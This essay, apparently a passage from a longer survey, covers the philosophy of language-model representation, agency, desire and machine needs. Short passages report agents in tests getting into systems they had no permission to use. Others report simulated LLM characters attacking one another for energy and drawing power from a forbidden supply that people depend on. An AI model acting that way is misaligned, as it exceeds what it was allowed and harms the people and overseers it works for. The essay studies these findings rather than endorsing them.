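Each model's top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys. But the models often treated the same intersection as different places, depending on the taxi's route to it. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions of the model trained on random routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have had to pass over buildings and other roads. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so random slips alone don't explain the model's errors.

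The test is strict, because a model fails on a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one route and not after the other. But the incoherence had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random detours, the proportion of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the model trained on the shortest routes. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The model trained on random routes still completed 97 per cent of journeys when half the turns were detours.

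These results show that a probe can succeed even when a model's map is very poor, but they don't overturn the main findings about Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests almost perfectly. It scored 0.98 for treating games that reach the same position alike, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. In both Othello and Manhattan, the models that learned from purposeful behaviour did worse than those that learned from random behaviour, probably in part because a model trained only on good routes can usually predict them without representing the other streets. People also write purposefully, so a language model may have similar gaps, although it learns from far more varied material than taxi routes.

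Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they gave ordinary language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two partial sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike in only 21 per cent of cases, and the best of the eight models did so in 53 per cent. Developers have since replaced those models. The test used only the models' answers, so it can't show whether they had a coherent internal state but failed to use it.

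### Colour, direction and place

Researchers can't calculate the correct internal state for ordinary language from a rulebook, so many have instead looked for a match between relations among a model's internal states and relations among the things that words describe. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to three early language models, including BERT. They compared the similarities among the resulting activations with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB, a system that assigns coordinates to colours according to how people see them. The match was modest, but greater than chance would explain.

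Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 and smaller models in 2022 by giving them a few examples of direction words in small grids made of text characters. The largest model could often apply a related word that was not among the examples. It could also adapt when they rotated all the directions, so that memorised associations would give wrong answers, but it did much worse when they assigned the words at random. Rotation preserves the relations among directions, as in the compass example, so the result suggests that the model had learned those relations from text and needed only a few examples to connect them to a grid.

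In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use linear probes to estimate the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Activations along certain directions followed the order of the events in time.

#### Why a match is not enough

Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such matches are easy to find, because almost any structure matches many others if one is free to choose which relations to compare, as Newman's objection showed. A match could also be a side effect. For example, people may write about turquoise and blue in similar ways because the colours look similar. A model that captured only how people use the words would then also match the colours, without relying on that match.

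Williams holds that a match gives a state its content only if the system exploits the match, which involves two conditions. The first is that the internal relation must affect what the system does. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to mirror relations among things around her. These differences represent nothing, because no process in her brain responds to them.

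The second is that the system's success must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if those neural distances affected the frog's behavior, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches food.

#### What happens when researchers alter the states

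Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Pavlick provided evidence on the first condition in 2024. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it made the capital more probable without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. At least some relations between vectors therefore affect what models do, though the mechanism is not simple.

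Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to meeting the second condition. They found the directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then shifted the activations for a city towards or away from its true location. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting them towards the true location helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

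Williams thinks the researchers in this study should have measured success by how probable the answer was in text, not by whether it was true, because both models had learned only by predicting text. He also points out that the researchers didn't test the rival explanation that the models rely on matching patterns in language.

His proposed experiment would compare the two explanations directly. In English texts, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities fitted the actual capitals more closely, and then make a separate adjustment towards the patterns in text. If

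improvement from matching the world > improvement from matching the text

at some layer, then the model relies there on a match with the world. For a base model, improvement would mean predicting text better. For a model trained on human ratings, it would mean giving more appropriate and truthful answers.

### Findings in larger models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced a chain of internal states in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model showed activity associated with Texas, which the prompt does not mention, between processing "Dallas" and answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced this activity with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

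Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the activity that represented smallness and the idea of an opposite was the same in all three languages, while other activity determined the language of the answer. This counts against the view that the model's states can only be about tokens, since the three languages use different tokens. But the states could still track a pattern of use that the three languages share, so the result doesn't show that they are about small things. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

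Other experiments examine how models keep track of what a text describes. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models attach a kind of internal label to each thing a text mentions and to its properties. This lets a model track which of two people lives where, for instance, even if it has never read about either person before. In 2025 Wu and colleagues trained a network to follow chains of variables in short programs, such as one in which *a* equals *b* and *b* equals 4. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, then developed a general method that worked whichever variables the program used. Training on prediction can therefore produce a general method, at least when the task rewards it.

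A model's general methods do not always determine its answer. Millière and Buckner also describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found a mechanism for evaluating logical arguments regardless of their subject matter. Other parts of the model could override this mechanism when an argument's conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. People, too, sometimes reject a valid argument because they don't believe its conclusion.

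Probes can also mislead researchers about large models. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true, and found that they did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had probably detected something that usually accompanies truth in simple statements, such as resemblance to sentences in Wikipedia. A high score on one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has an internal state that represents truth in general.

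### Is success at prediction the right kind of success?

A base model succeeds at pre-training when its output agrees with the text, even if the text is false. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A base model that continued to write "Warsaw" would still be succeeding by this standard.

A base model is trained to predict text, but some of its internal states could still be about Poland, because how its success is measured doesn't determine how it succeeds. A pupil who is marked on whether her answers match those at the back of a textbook can memorise the printed answers or do the sums. If she does the sums, facts about numbers explain her marks. A base model could similarly predict text using internal states that match the world. In Williams's example, a model imitating someone with poor geography might start from a country's true capital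 and then alter its answer to suit the speaker.

A misprint in the textbook would distinguish a pupil who calculates answers from one who memorises them. Similarly, a language model can usefully be tested on facts that people often get wrong in writing, such as which city is a country's capital. If a base model had one state for the actual capital and another for what the writer believes, and used both to predict what the writer would say, its success would depend partly on the first state matching the world. If its only state followed the common error, a match with the world would add nothing to the explanation of its success. Even the first result would not satisfy teleosemanticists who think that content depends on what training rewarded.

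### Which positions could an experiment count against?

Several of the positions make claims about what training produces, and these are open to evidence:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models learn only word statistics | States that track a described situation and guide predictions in unfamiliar cases |
| Text lacks the information needed to learn about the world (Bender and Koller) | A text-only model whose success depends on matching the world more than on matching patterns in text |
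| Models have learned the roles of human concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Internal relations that change whenever someone rewords the same facts |
| Prediction can select states for tracking the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | A match with patterns in text that explains success better wherever the two differ |
| Understanding requires learning by acting (Pezzulo and colleagues) | A system trained only on recordings whose states are as coherent and useful in new cases as those of one that learned by acting |

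The Othello results already count heavily against the first claim in its general form. Researchers still need Williams's comparison to assess the second and fourth claims. The incoherent maps and the seating puzzles are some evidence against the third, though only for the models tested.

Evidence can also test Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model could have beliefs only about tokens, and the shared states for three languages are already some evidence against it. Their claim that a literal meaning requires an intention can't be tested this way, because it is about what meaning is. Lederman and Mahowald's library view could still be true given every result in the table, since copied words would keep their derivative meaning.

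No result of this kind could refute Searle. A man in a room could carry out Othello-GPT's calculations by hand. If someone changed the numbers that encode the disc on E6, he would hand out different moves without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle would take this as another case of symbols causing symbols. Enactivists can also remain unconvinced, because a probe could show that a model has a state that tracks danger, but not that the danger is bad for the model.

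These experiments have a different limit for externalists and teleosemanticists. The Swamp LLM has the same weights as its trained double, so every probe and intervention would give the same results for both. Anyone who thinks history helps determine content therefore also needs evidence about how the model was trained and where its words came from.

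## Whether artificial systems have, or could have, goals of their own

Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but the version trained on random games makes legal moves without trying to win. A system can therefore represent a situation without pursuing any aim in it. Agents built on language models do seem to pursue aims, and philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to having a goal.

Suppose an online bookshop charges some customers twice, and its owner gives a coding agent access to the website's code and asks it to fix the fault. The agent runs the existing tests, finds that one fails, and changes a file. When it reruns the tests, that one passes but another fails, so it undoes part of the change and tries something else. After forty minutes all the tests pass and it stops. If the agent had a goal, was it the agent's own, or only the owner's?

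### Acting because of what it leads to

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency broadly, as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. The coding agent seems to have this capacity because it changes files, but a glacier also changes a valley, so a definition of agency has to explain what makes a change an action. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) begins with the fact that nothing a glacier does is a success or a failure. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping but is not an agent, so agency requires something more.

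Fred Dretske's additional requirement was learning. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in the state that red pellets cause, partly because that state correlates with red pellets. Dretske counted the pecking as an action governed by thought. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, fits the same description. It learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlated with pictures of pandas, but it was not pursuing anything.

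AlexNet was trained by supervised learning. The training program supplied the right label for each picture, and AlexNet's answer did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situation it meets next. To do well, it may have to take a step that brings no reward itself but makes a later reward possible. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and argues that it makes reinforcement learners agents.

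He illustrates it with a method called Q-learning. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program moves the estimate in the direction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

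Suppose a simple coding system can either submit a guess, for a reward of 2, or run the tests, for no reward. The tests reveal the fault, and the system can then fix it for a reward of 10, which ends the task. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its new target.

1. The system runs the tests, earns nothing, and then mends the fault. The estimate for mending rises by 10 + 0 − 0 = 10.
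2. The next time it runs the tests, the estimate for running them rises by 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.
3. The estimate for guessing never exceeds 2, so the system now prefers to run the tests, although running them has never earned a reward.

Developers usually train language models by other methods, such as reinforcing every step of an attempt that ended well, but these can also favour a step because of what it leads to. Next-token prediction is more like AlexNet's training, because the text supplies the right token and the model's guess doesn't change the text.

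In later work, Butlin applied his criterion to language models, and the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise his verdicts. A chatbot without post-training is a borderline case, since it might still learn systematically within a conversation. A chatbot trained on human ratings qualifies, though its training covers single replies and not whole conversations. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates each of its attempts and uses the results in the next. The bookshop's agent resembles Reflexion because each failed test changes what it does next.

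Dretske and Butlin both require learning for agency, which excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts the requirement without fully defending it. Butlin's criterion is therefore more convincing as a way to distinguish AlexNet from a reinforcement learner than as a reason to deny that a well-designed machine that does not learn could be an agent.

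### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does not look for a single dividing line. He rates systems on five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. ChatGPT without additions does poorly on two of them, because it acts only when someone prompts it and produces only text. The coding agent does better:

| Dimension | What it measures | The bookshop's coding agent |
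|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Heading for certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Recovers when its own change breaks another test |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt, and relying on learning more than built-in knowledge | Needs a request to start, then works alone for forty minutes |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Changes the website itself, though nothing physical |
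| Planning | Choosing steps for what they make possible later | Runs tests in order to find the fault |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on and endorse or reject | Disputed |

Dung follows Dennett on the simplest level of goal-directedness, holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people predict or understand what it does. A chess program meets this standard because people can explain its moves by saying that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense because it does not keep returning to any particular state.

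Dung's higher level requires the system to represent both what an action would lead to and how valuable that result would be. The simple system that learned to run the tests doesn't meet this requirement, because it stores the number 9 for running them but doesn't predict how they will turn out. Its control is therefore habitual. The bookshop's agent can write out a plan with predicted results for its steps, but whether those predictions guide the steps depends on the agent's internal states.

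Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their surroundings may act for reasons. Dung thinks this confuses intentionality with the higher level of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then revise or endorse them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in less sophisticated ways. He also assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, an assumption he calls controversial.

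The enactive definition gives a different verdict because it requires an agent's norms to come from the conditions of its own survival, and nothing happens to the coding agent if the bookshop's tests never pass. Butlin, Dung and the enactivists could still agree about everything the coding agent did in those forty minutes. Their disagreement goes beyond the word "agent" because enactivists also hold that meaning depends on their kind of agency.

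### Attributing beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in the 2026 journal version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

According to interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals its behaviour promotes, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the behaviour to promote them. The bookshop's owner could say that the agent changed a file because it wanted the tests to pass and believed the fault was in that file. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe coding agents this way. They also cite a 2024 study of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had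 already played the responder.

They do not think it matters that a model acts mainly by writing, because a person who did nothing but send and receive messages could still have beliefs and desires. This seems right, though such a person would also have a good deal that a model lacks, including a body that gets hungry.

Representationalists, by contrast, require the right internal states as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this to make the question easier to settle, since researchers can inspect a model's activations completely. Millière and Buckner describe four tests for a belief-like state that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024. The state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model writes. Current measurement methods do not meet this standard,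 so whether models have beliefs remains an open question.

#### The argument from ordinary talk

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which Millière and Buckner summarise. They argue that people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, so the fact that people say, quite literally, that chatbots answer questions is some justification for thinking that chatbots do. On their view, answering makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies people in thinking that a chatbot answered also justifies them in thinking that it has beliefs and intentions.

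The argument can also be reversed. If answering requires beliefs, evidence that a chatbot lacks beliefs is evidence that it only seemed to answer. People also say that a cash machine refused to give them money, but few would infer that it had decided anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people drop the claim about the cash machine when pressed, but not the claim about the chatbot, which can explain and correct its answer. This reply is fair, but the case then rests on what chatbots can do, and how people ordinarily talk adds little to it.

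#### Instability

Slightly rewording a request can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a system whose behaviour shifts so easily hardly seems to be pursuing any goal. They suggest two replies that deserve further work.

One view is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An instance playing chess has the goal of winning, even though it has no interest in poetry. This view suits a bookshop's agent whose goal needs to last only forty minutes. It does not help if, when the owner phrased one instruction differently halfway through, the agent would have abandoned the task or solved a different problem.

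The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs vary because it does not always say what it believes. This explanation risks fitting anything a model might write. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which answers would fail to please a given user and see whether the model avoids them. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves propose measuring whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes.

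There are further reasons to doubt that coding agents have goals of their own. Users set the goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. The agent's behaviour also comes from several sources, including pre-training, later training, the company's standing instructions and the user's request, and these may form a patchwork rather than one set of desires. The doubt about memory is weaker than it looks, because developers can give an agent stored notes. Receiving a goal from someone else is not decisive either, since employees do this every day. But an employee who fixes a website because her boss asked her to also wants her salary, and perhaps her boss's good opinion, while it is much harder to say what a coding agent wants the fix for.

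### Longer tasks and unsanctioned aims

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but adds that its present tasks cannot reliably measure longer times.

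These results bear on goal-directedness because mistakes accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros make the point with a cake: an agent that is 98 per cent accurate in planning and following the recipe could still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 200 steps, each step goes right 98 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

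0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 per cent. An agent that often completes such tasks must either make far fewer mistakes or notice and repair them. Coding agents visibly do the latter when they respond to failed tests, and this is what Dung means by heading for a state despite disturbances. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that it was too early to judge whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents. On this question the evidence now favours the view that they can.

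A forum post, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, calls the link between completing long tasks and "want"-like behaviour almost tautological. The link is close if wanting something only means steering towards it despite obstacles. But the steering may belong to the whole system rather than to the model. A harness could repeatedly prompt a model for the next useful step, and together they could complete a long task even if the model had no tendency to pursue anything unprompted.

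In some tests, agents have also pursued aims that nobody had approved, such as getting into systems they had no permission to use. This counts against the claim that an agent's goals are just those given in its instructions. It is weaker evidence that the agent has goals of its own in any deeper sense, because access to another system can be a way to complete the assigned task or get a high score. Such behavior is to be expected on Butlin's account, since a learner that is sensitive to instrumental value will tend to do whatever leads to success as measured in training, including things its developers did not foresee and would have forbidden.

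### Having a goal and wanting something

Butlin accepts that many language agents have goals but denies that they have desires. The slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain his view with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds. He doesn't enjoy listening, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, yet most people would hesitate to say that he wants radios to be on, or that he has any reason to turn them on.

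Butlin concludes that a desire must meet two further conditions. The system must use it in practical reasoning, so that choosing an action well means choosing one that serves the objective. The system must also acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. People whose desires conflict, for example, get frustrated and may give one up, and their interests grow or fade depending on what they do.

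Butlin's test case is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, with 25 characters controlled by a language model. Each character has a biography, a list of goals and a store of memories. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin counts such characters as agents. But they fail the second condition because their designers wrote their goals, and the characters do not revise those goals when they reflect on their memories.

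Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini take the opposite view. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they say that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs". In their work on wellbeing, they argue that on most leading theories of mind, this is enough to really have them. They add that a system has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about each movement explain what it does. This excludes puppets but not the bookshop's agent, because nobody at the company that built the agent had any thoughts about its particular changes to the code.

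That requirement distinguishes the agent from a puppet, but Radioman also meets it, so it doesn't answer Butlin. His second condition explains what the coding agent seems to lack. If the owner cancels the job after thirty minutes and asks for a poem about the sea, the agent writes the poem, and nothing in it has to adjust to leaving the repair unfinished. However, this describes only how developers have trained and used agents so far. An agent that learned over months, and revised its objectives when they conflicted, could meet both conditions without a body.

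Things other than survival could be good or bad for a system. The slides set out three theories of wellbeing. If a life goes well when its desires are satisfied, any system with real desires has something at stake, whether or not it can die. If a good life consists of things such as knowledge and achievement, an unconscious agent might have some of them. If only pleasure and pain count, and these have to be conscious, an unconscious agent has nothing at stake.

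Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a being need not be conscious for things to be good for it. They imagine a being that does everything a person does but experiences nothing, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. They think this makes no difference to whether its achievements are good for it. The example shows that this particular experience adds nothing, but someone who thinks consciousness is required can reply that the being still doesn't experience its achievements.

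### Building a machine with needs

Enactivists will not accept desires as a substitute for bodily need, but engineers might be able to build need into a machine. Most proposals for doing so begin with homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps certain variables within bounds. A person, for example, sweats when her temperature rises and shivers when it falls. In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that responded to out-of-bounds readings by changing its own settings at random until the readings were back within bounds.

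A household thermostat also keeps a variable within bounds, but that variable is the temperature of a room, and the thermostat usually isn't damaged if the room freezes. Control of this sort can create a need only if the machine's own operation depends on the variable, such as the charge in its battery.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed in 2014 how a learner could derive its rewards from its bodily state. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, gives each internal variable *hᵢ* an ideal value *hᵢ*\*. The drive *D* measures how far the whole state *H* is from the ideal. In a simple version it is the ordinary distance:

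*D*(*H*) = √[(*h₁*\* − *h₁*)² + (*h₂*\* − *h₂*)² + …]

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H* before) − *D*(*H* after)

A hypothetical robot has a battery that lasts longest at 60 per cent charge and motors that work best at 30 °C. Its battery is at 30 per cent and its motors are at 70 °C, so it is 30 units from one ideal and 40 from the other. Its drive, the combined distance from both ideals, is √(900 + 1,600) = 50. If it adds 30 per cent to its charge, its drive falls to 40, and the reward is the reduction of 10. If the robot had already been at both ideals, the same charging would have raised its drive from 0 to 30, for a reward of −30. Whether charging is good or bad therefore depends on the robot's condition, much as the appeal of food depends on how hungry a person is.

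The formula also prevents an obvious kind of cheating. Over any series of actions, the intermediate values cancel, so that

*r₁* + *r₂* + … + *rₙ* = *D*(*H* at the start) − *D*(*H* at the end)

A robot gains nothing by draining its battery in order to recharge it, because the reward it loses by draining equals the reward it gains by recharging. If later rewards count for less, the robot ends up worse off, because the loss comes first.

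#### Robots that can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots vulnerable to harm, whereas engineers usually make them tougher. The robots would be built from soft materials that can tear, with sensors spread through them to register their condition. Such a robot would have to regulate itself to stay in working order, so what it sensed would matter to it. Man and Damasio hoped that it might develop something equivalent to feelings.

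Their paper is a proposal and does not report a robot that feels. It addresses a weakness in ordinary robots, whose cameras can record a flame and a sponge without either making any difference to the robot. In a soft robot, a flame would threaten the material that does the sensing.

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set a higher standard in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They argued that putting a program in a robot with sensors and motors lets its actions affect what it senses next, but doesn't give it a perspective of its own, because its designer still decides what counts as success. They turned the enactivist ideas of self-production and adaptivity into two design principles. The system must be able to generate its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits within which it can survive.

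These principles are hard to satisfy. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo described simulated robots that steered towards lights and whose artificial neurons changed their connections when their activity went out of bounds. When he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, it went the wrong way at first, but some robots gradually recovered. The robots regulated themselves impressively, but the bounds were numbers in a program, and a robot that failed to recover would have lost nothing. The experiment partly illustrates the second principle but not the first. Froese and Ziemke concluded that engineers should create conditions in which such a system could form itself, rather than specify its needs in advance.

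### Language models that can run out of energy

Some researchers have used simulations to give language models something like a need. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put characters controlled by various models into a simple world based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of a society. Each character uses energy and dies when it runs out. It can gather food, share it, reproduce, or attack other characters. Masumori and Ikegami did not program the characters to try to survive.

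When food was plentiful, characters shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others for their energy at rates of over 80 per cent. In another test, the characters were told to fetch treasure. All of them complied when the route was safe, but compliance fell to as little as 33 per cent when it led through deadly poison.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a related simulation in which agents need power to keep going and can take it from a forbidden supply that people depend on. Of the 11 models, some almost never used the forbidden supply, some exploited it, and others turned to it mainly when power was scarce.

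Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on text gives models rules of thumb for survival. This is plausible, since people often write about creatures that flee danger and fight over food. It is also a reason not to infer that the models had anything at stake. When a character died, the simulation removed it, but the model that chose its moves was unchanged. A novelist can write convincingly about a starving man's choices without being hungry. The 11 models also behaved very differently from one another despite facing the same supposed need, which suggests that training shaped what they did.

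A better experiment would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of needing energy. Researchers could call the energy "blue points" and the characters' deaths "removal", and keep every rule the same. If the characters stopped defending their supply, the behaviour would have depended on associations with words such as "death". If they learned to defend it anyway, because running out prevented them from achieving other things, that would be good evidence of sensitivity to instrumental value. Neither result would show that running out was bad for the model.

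### Is a programmed need only another designer's variable?

A critic can object that in all these projects the programmer chooses the target. This is as true of a program that must keep its energy above zero as of one that must make the tests pass, and naming a variable "energy" does not mean the machine is hungry.

One objection to calling a programmed variable a need is that a programmer put it there. The usual reply is that evolution gave humans their needs too, and thirst is no less real for that. This answers the objection about origin, but it does not show that the variable is a need, because evolution produced bodies that stop working without water, which is more than setting a target.

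The important factor is therefore how the variable is connected to the system's continued existence. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a rule removes a character when its energy reaches zero. A programmer could change the rule to remove characters when their energy reaches 100, and they would then survive by keeping their energy low. But a robot's motors cannot run on a flat battery, however its program is edited. The robot's dependence on charge is a fact about the robot itself, even though somebody designed it.

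An enactivist can accept this and still find the robot's need too shallow. A robot with a flat battery keeps all its parts and can carry on when someone recharges it a year later, whereas a cell without energy falls apart. Man and Damasio's soft robot is closer to the cell, because a tear damages the robot itself, but it does not have to do anything to stay whole on a shelf. A designed machine would be fully precarious if it had to keep rebuilding its own materials, so having a designer is no obstacle in principle. Present machines do not rebuild themselves in this way. Language models face a further difficulty because a company can keep copies of the weights, and little may depend on whether any one run continues.

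### Does meaning need stakes?

Suppose the bookshop's agent misreads an old test record and ends up in an internal state that normally occurs when the tests pass, although one has failed. If its training rewarded code that actually passed, a teleosemanticist can call that state false, even though the agent has nothing to lose by the error. An enactivist may answer that the state is an error only for the owner, who wanted the site fixed.

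Engineers could give the agent stakes by installing it in a machine that must earn its electricity by repairing websites, and that decays if it earns too little. The agent's state would have the same causes as before and lead it to do the same things with the code. It is hard to see why the state would now be about the tests if it wasn't already. The difference is that a mistaken state could now harm the machine. An enactivist could insist that the state has content only once this risk exists, but would then have to explain how the risk makes the state be about one thing and not another.

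Meaning may still require some kind of agency. Under David Papineau's rule for content, what a state represents depends on the behaviour it guides and the end that behaviour serves. If a system did nothing with its states, the rule could not assign them any content. The agency required is closer to Butlin's conception than to the enactivists', because it consists of actions that succeed or fail depending on how the world is, and an agent can act in this way without being able to die.

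Having something at stake seems to matter more for wanting, and perhaps for some kinds of understanding, than for reference. An operator on an emergency line can warn a caller about a hot kettle without caring what happens to him. She still means the warning, because she says it to keep him from touching the kettle. A chatbot might mean it too, if it chose the sentence for its effect on the caller. But the operator also knows what it is for a burn to be bad for someone, perhaps partly because she can be burned herself.
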